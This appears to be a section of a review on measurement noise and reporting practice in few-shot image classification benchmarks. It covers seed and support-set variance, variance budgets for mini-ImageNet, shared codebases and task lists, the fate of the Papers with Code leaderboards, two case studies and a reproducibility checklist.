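In studies of related problems, the spread between training runs varies widely. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) trained a system that learns new classes in stages. With a convolutional network on mini-ImageNet, its results ranged from 51.0% to 52.3% over five seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100, results with the same kind of network ranged from 17.9% to 28.5% over 15 seeds. *Fair Comparison* (2021), which trained classifiers for similar-looking categories on one to ten images per class, also found differences of several points between repeated runs.

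Averaging several seeds helps, but only up to a point. Suppose researchers average k runs that share the same test data and settings. If each run has variance V and any two runs have correlation ρ because of what they share, Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the average as

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV.

The first term shrinks with more runs and the second approaches ρV. If each run has a standard deviation of 1 point and the correlation is 0.5, averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation of the mean to 0.74 points, and no number of runs can reduce it below 0.71. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore advise varying as many sources of randomness as possible between runs, including the data split. This takes no more computation than varying only the starting weights. In their experiments, 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the hyperparameter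 search for each run.

They propose judging two methods by the probability that one beats the other in a random pair of runs. A method counts as better if it wins significantly more than half the time and its win rate could plausibly be as high as 75%. In their simulations, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and had a false-positive rate of about 10%. Their test missed about 30% and had a false-positive rate of about 5%.

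### Support images and seeds in a nested design

When researchers change the support set and the seed together, they cannot tell which caused a change in accuracy. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2026) separate the two with a nested design in *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models*. For each of 11 medical image datasets and each number of shots, they drew 20 support sets and used the same 20 for every method. They ran each method that involves randomness with three optimisation seeds per support set, for a total of 60 runs. They averaged the results over the three seeds, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 20 averages.

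The choice of support images made a large difference to accuracy. On a set of COVID-19 X-rays, CoOp's accuracy ranged from 33.9% with the worst support set to 74.4% with the best. For TaskRes, another method for adapting image and text models, the standard deviation between support sets fell from 7.4 points with one image per class to 2.3 points with 16, averaged over the 11 datasets. Kang and colleagues also report the mean of the four worst draws, because a hospital with one small set of labelled images cannot average over 20 sets.

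Averaging three seeds does not remove their effect completely. If σ²_support and σ²_seed are the two variances, the variance between the 20 averages is

σ²_support + σ²_seed / 3.

Researchers can estimate σ²_seed from the differences between runs that share a support set, then subtract a third of it from the variance between the averages. Kang and colleagues report only the spread between the averages, so their figures still include a small amount of variation from the seed.

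Their seeds also capture less variation than mini-ImageNet training seeds would, because all the methods start from the same pre-trained BiomedCLIP network and the seeds affect only its adaptation. The equivalent design for mini-ImageNet would train the extractor several times and test every copy on the same tasks. Support images need no separate treatment on mini-ImageNet, because each test task draws new ones, so the reported interval already includes their effect.

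### A variance budget for mini-ImageNet

The table compares these sources of variation with the printed interval for a 5-shot score. Figures are standard deviations in percentage points, except in the checkpoint row, which gives losses in accuracy. The gap column assumes that both methods are tested on the same tasks and classes but trained independently.

| Source | One score | Gap between two methods | Measured on mini-ImageNet? | In the printed interval? |
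|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 test tasks | 0.33 | about 0.3 | score yes, gap estimated | yes |
| Test photographs | at most 0.8 | at most 0.6 | no, calculated | no |
| 20 test classes | 2.5 | about 0.6 | score yes, gap inferred from flip rates | no |
| Choice of checkpoint | loss of 0.7 to 1.2 | up to 0.5 | no, FC100 | no |
| Training seed | 0.6 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 3.1 | yes, as a range | no |
| Random, untuned settings | 4.2 | depends on tuning | yes | no |

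The figures come from different networks and studies, so combining them gives only a rough guide. New classes bring new photographs, so the class row already includes the variation in the photograph row. If the remaining sources are independent, combining tasks, classes and the lower seed figure gives a margin of about ±5 points for one score, compared with the printed ±0.66.

The same calculation gives an uncertainty of about ±2 points for the gap between two methods with one training run each, or about ±6 with the higher figure for seed variation. Five training runs per method would reduce the lower estimate to about ±1.5. Even unlimited training runs would leave about ±1.3, nearly all of it from the choice of 20 test classes.

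## Reporting practices proposed for comparable results

Researchers have proposed fixes for most of the problems described so far. These range from adding a column to a table, which takes minutes, to work that takes weeks of computing. Each fix solves only some of the problems, so a convincing comparison needs several.

### Labels for every score

The easiest remedy is to group the rows of a results table by extractor, so that readers compare Conv-4 scores only with other Conv-4 scores. Hu and colleagues' advice to report the extractor and its pre-training data also helps stop readers from crediting a method with the gain from a better network. Many papers already name the network, but "ResNet-12" can refer to networks with anywhere from 2.6 to 12.4 million parameters, so a useful label includes the parameter count. Each row can also list the image size, the number of training classes (64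 or 80), any access to the unlabelled query images, and whether the score is copied or re-run.

Recent papers still omit such labels. The main mini-ImageNet table from Malo and colleagues has columns for the distance function and fine-tuning, but none for the feature extractor. They discuss ProtoNet's higher scores with ResNet-12 in the text, so someone who reads only the table will miss them.

### Common code

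Chen and colleagues released the code for their six-method comparison as CloserLookFewShot. LibFewShot, by Li and colleagues, implements 18 methods in one codebase. Shared code removes accidental differences in software, image preparation and test procedure. LibFewShot also gives all methods the same training techniques, except where a technique or network is a method's main contribution.

The drawback is that someone has to port each method to the library and check it against the original. A bug or poor default setting then affects every comparison that uses the library, and LibFewShot's weak re-run of LEO shows that this can happen.

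Only some papers follow these practices. Malo and colleagues, for instance, wrote their own data loader for mini-ImageNet. Research on CLIP is more uniform, because many papers reuse CoOp's datasets and training settings. For example, Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski (2025), in *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, compared four prompt-learning methods on one frozen CLIP network, with the same splits and image preparation for each of nine datasets.

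However, a shared protocol can spread its flaws to the papers that use it. In their 2026 study of CLIP classifiers that blend text and image vectors, Li and colleagues point out that the CoOp protocol supplies labelled validation images in addition to the few training images. They add that the settings for the original Tip-Adapter, another popular method, were chosen on the test set.

### Released weights, features and task lists

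Two groups that use the same code can still end up with different networks. Releasing the trained weights solves this, and for adaptation methods that leave the extractor frozen, the feature vectors are enough. The files are small. The table estimates their sizes for mini-ImageNet with the wide ResNet-12, at four bytes per number:

| File | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor weights | 12.4 million numbers | 50 MB |
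| Features of the test images | 12,000 vectors of 640 numbers | 31 MB |
| Task list | 10,000 tasks of 100 images | 4 MB |
| Accuracy on each task | 10,000 numbers | 0.04 MB |

The blending study's release is a good example to follow. It includes the code, the cached features, the records of all 4,800 experimental conditions and a script that rebuilds every table and figure without a GPU. It also includes features of augmented images, which other researchers could not compute from the features of the originals. Researchers still need the extractor's weights to run methods that fine-tune it.

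Methods are often tested on different random tasks. A fixed task list prevents this and also makes paired tests possible, provided that researchers publish each method's accuracy on every task. Lafargue and colleagues published their code, seeds, task descriptions and per-task accuracies in a repository called FSL-benchmark-again. On MSCOCO with ten shots, their paired test detects a difference of only 0.20 ± 0.16 points between fine-tuning and the nearest class mean with DINOv2 features. On the much smaller aircraft test set with five shots, the difference is 1.3 ± 2.0 points, which is inconclusive.

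They acknowledge that fixing seeds and saving task accuracies makes a benchmark more complicated to use. The repository also doesn't directly help with mini-ImageNet, because its tasks come from Meta-Dataset's test sets.

Publishing only a random seed is a weak substitute for publishing the list of sampled tasks, because every task can change if one program draws an extra random number before sampling them.

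### FLEX and the number of tasks

The most complete set of rules on tasks and statistics comes from research on language. *FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for few-shot text classification when comparable test suites used anywhere from one to 1,000 tasks. The benchmark requires all methods to run on the same tasks, and its software computes a checksum of the generated tasks so that two groups can confirm theirs match. For each method, it reports the mean, confidence interval, standard deviation and every individual task result.

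FLEX uses 90 test tasks for each dataset, plus another 90 without labelled examples. Bragg and colleagues chose this number to balance precision against computation, because some methods fine-tune a large language model for every task. Unlike in mini-ImageNet tasks, the number of labelled examples is drawn separately for each class, from one to five, so a method cannot rely on balanced support sets. Methods get no validation or unlabelled data for the test tasks.

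On mini-ImageNet, 90 tasks would be a small sample. With ProtoNet's 5-shot spread of 8.2 points, the interval would be ±1.7 for one score and ±2.4 for the difference between two methods tested on separate tasks. Testing both methods on the same tasks would narrow the interval for the difference to about ±1.4 if their accuracies correlated as strongly as they did on Traffic Signs, which is still too wide to confirm a one-point lead. However, 90 tasks would take much less time to run. Transductive fine-tuning, at 20.8 seconds per task, would finish them in about half an hour, compared with 58 hours for 10,000 tasks. Mini-ImageNet's 12,000 test images would also be enough for 90 tasks without reusing any, so the result would extend to new photographs.

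Researchers can run thousands of tasks when a method adapts quickly and fewer when it adapts slowly, as long as they publish the number of tasks, the task results and whether tasks share images.

### Larger benchmarks

Tiered-ImageNet has 160 novel classes, eight times as many as mini-ImageNet. If sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of classes, the uncertainty that the choice of classes adds to an accuracy gap would fall from about 0.6 points to 0.2. Training takes longer because there are 351 base classes instead of 64. The classes also come from ImageNet, so using them doesn't solve the problem of extractors whose pre-training covered the test classes.

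Meta-Dataset combines ten datasets and varies the number of classes and examples across tasks, to address the reliance on one source of images and on 5-way tasks with a fixed number of shots. It needs far more storage and computing than mini-ImageNet, and its average across datasets can hide large gains on one and losses on another. Some of its test sets, such as textures, are too small for more than a few tasks without reusing images.

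Lafargue and colleagues describe a shift towards Meta-Dataset and the CoOp datasets, but the small benchmarks remain in use. In 2026, Malo and colleagues tested on Omniglot and on mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC100, each of which has 20 novel classes. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its own field, where older datasets with known problems are even becoming more popular.

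### What became of the leaderboards

For years, researchers looked up the best published scores on Papers with Code, a community website launched in 2018. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), which promotes its own site as a successor, Meta shut Papers with Code down in July 2025 and the leaderboards are gone. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that the lost benchmark tables and links to code cannot be fully recovered, but Coursera states that the site's data remain publicly available. Both could be true if the surviving files are exports that lack part of the site's history.

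The Papers with Code leaderboards were never a good guide to fair comparison, because they organised results by task, dataset and metric, with no place for the extractor, the training classes or access to query images. Contributors could only add these details elsewhere, for instance in a method's name. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy alone would put a transductive WRN-28-10 system above an inductive Conv-4 system without showing why.

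Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models, has announced a continuation of Papers with Code. It accepts only models that are public on Hugging Face and work with the company's evaluation software. These requirements make scores easier to check but exclude many older results. In a June 2026 forum post, Niels, from Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote that he was reviving Papers with Code with AI agents that extract results from papers, and was verifying the results himself for now.

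Scores are easier to extract than the experimental conditions behind them. *MetaLead* (2026), a collection of 3,568 hand-labelled results, leaves out finer conditions because earlier research found that annotators often disagree about them. The graph-learning leaderboard has the same difficulty, and its developers warn that it may merge results from different protocols.

Even an imperfect leaderboard can expose weak baselines. The graph-learning project found that in 57.3% of papers reporting results on Cornell, a small dataset, the best known score for a plain neural network beats every more elaborate method in the paper. A similar search on mini-ImageNet would find a much stronger ProtoNet with ResNet-12 than the one *Meta-Baseline* used for comparison.

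### Case one: Sum12 against a re-run ProtoNet

Malo and colleagues followed several of these practices. They re-trained ProtoNet with its original extractor, printed its published and re-run scores in the same table, and acknowledged that the re-run scored 1.1 points lower at 1-shot and 2.1 lower at 5-shot. Both extractors used the same training tasks, the same seed (42) and early stopping. At 1-shot, Sum12 stopped after about 31,000 tasks and ProtoNet after about 59,000, so Sum12's advantage did not come from longer training.

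The trained Sum12 network beats the re-run ProtoNet on mini-ImageNet's test images. Its 1-shot lead is 4.5 points, with an interval of ±1.2 that counts only variation between test tasks, and the lead also exceeds the wider open interval. The 5-shot result is weaker, because Sum12 leads the re-run by 3.3 points but the published ProtoNet by only 1.25, which is within the open interval of about ±2.1.

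It is less certain that the lead would remain after retraining. Malo and colleagues report averaging three independent training runs in all experiments, but they also list repeated runs as future work and give no spread between runs for mini-ImageNet. By the rough variance budget above, the uncertainty in a gap is between ±2 and ±6 points with one run per method, and between ±1.6 and ±3.7 with three. The 1-shot lead exceeds the pessimistic end of the range only if there really were three runs with different seeds. Fixing the seed at 42 makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much results vary between seeds.

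It is also unclear what caused the gain. Sum12 has about 1.9 million parameters, about 17 times as many as Conv-4, so an ordinary network of the same size might have gained as much. On mini-ImageNet, Malo and colleagues also replaced the simple averaging of Sum12's seven branches with a learned gating step, but did not measure its effect separately on that dataset.

Malo and colleagues report mixed results on other benchmarks. Sum12 beat ProtoNet in all 16 comparisons on CIFAR-FS but in only nine of 16 on FC100. An Inception module, an older design with parallel branches, beat the basic Sum12 in 14 of 16 comparisons on CIFAR-FS. The evidence therefore supports replacing Conv-4 with a larger multi-branch extractor in ProtoNet, but not the specific rule that the filter sizes in each branch add up to 12. Malo and colleagues ran no significance tests and name paired tests on identical tasks as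 a next step.

### Case two: CLIP prompts and lost image lists

The second case does not involve mini-ImageNet. Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, ask whether CoOp learns more numbers than it needs. CoOp's prompt is a matrix P of 16 vectors with 512 numbers each, or 8,192 in total. They replace it with a product of two thin matrices,

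P = BA,

where B is 16 × 4 and A is 4 × 512. This leaves 2,112 numbers to learn, or 2,048 if B stays fixed at random values. They tested the idea on seven datasets with two CLIP networks and three seeds.

In an appendix, they disclose that they could not recover the original split files, the stored few-shot samples or the lists of images. The full configurations and run logs are missing too. Later groups therefore cannot test a new method on exactly the same images and would have to draw new support images, which adds the most noise at 1-shot, as in the medical-image study by Kang and colleagues.

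The missing files do not make the original comparison unfair. Tonoy and colleagues state that all versions shared the same splits, optimiser, schedule and augmentation, but readers cannot verify that the images were identical.

The large, consistent effects are still credible. With 16 shots, training A with B frozen averages about 89%, and training B with A frozen averages about 78%. The factorised prompt also does better on classes left out of its training. On the larger CLIP network, it beats the full prompt in all 21 combinations of dataset and number of shots, measured by the harmonic mean of accuracy on seen and unseen classes. These combinations are not independent because they share datasets, but even if each dataset is counted only once, the chance that the factorised prompt would win on all seven by luck is 1 in 128.

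The claims of equal accuracy are weaker. The main text calls the factorised prompt "statistically indistinguishable" from an ordinary prompt of similar size at 4 and 16 shots, and their average scores differ by less than 0.3 points. However, the appendix states that the audit recovered no significance or equivalence tests and that the standard deviations do not establish equivalence. Three seeds are too few to establish it. If the difference between methods has a standard deviation of s, its 95% interval is ±4.30 × s/√3, or about ±2.5s. If s were 0.5 points, the interval would be ±1.2 points, and a real difference of one point could go undetected.

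The main transfer table, which tests a B matrix learned on another dataset, also omits the four dataset pairs that involve aircraft photographs. On the 12 pairs shown, training A with B fixed trails CoOp by 0.2 points. The appendix reports the other four pairs. The gap is 3.8 points on the two where aircraft is the target, and 0.6 points over all 16 pairs. These results show that a fixed B usually lowers accuracy by a small amount.

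### A checklist

The following steps are in rough order of value for effort:

1. Label every score with the extractor and its parameter count, the pre-training data, the training classes, the image size, any access to query images, and whether it is copied or re-run.
2. Save the image lists, task lists, task accuracies and full configuration during each run, and publish them with the weights or features.
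3. Run all methods on the same tasks and report the paired difference with its interval, the number of tasks and whether they share images.
4. Re-run a plain baseline and the closest earlier method with the same extractor and equal tuning, and print their published scores alongside.
5. Train each method with at least three different seeds, preferably five, and report every result.
6. Repeat the main comparison on a benchmark with more novel classes.

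The first three steps need almost no extra training. The last three can multiply the computation required, so a group with little hardware might limit them to the one or two comparisons that matter most to its claim.

### The case against a fixed protocol

The main objection to standardisation is that any fixed protocol favours some methods over others. LibFewShot's shared recipe lowered RENet's score and raised MTL's. FSL-benchmark-again uses about five query images per class at 5-shot because this narrows the intervals, but it gives transductive methods fewer query images to use. FLEX's ban on unlabelled data excludes methods that some users could apply in practice.

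The effect on new extractors could be worse. If every paper had to use ResNet-12, Sum12 would be excluded. A transformer trained with settings chosen for convolutional networks might look worse than it is, and researchers would have less reason to develop one. A permanent public task list also encourages researchers to tune their methods to those tasks.

These are good reasons to standardise the test but not the training. The photographs, the tasks and the information a method may use can stay fixed while the extractor and training recipe vary, as long as each result is labelled with the extractor and recipe used. Researchers who propose a new extractor can test it with a few standard adaptation methods, and those who propose a new adaptation method can report one result with shared settings and one with their own. To discourage tuning to the fixed list of tasks, benchmark organisers could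 hold back a second set drawn from other classes.
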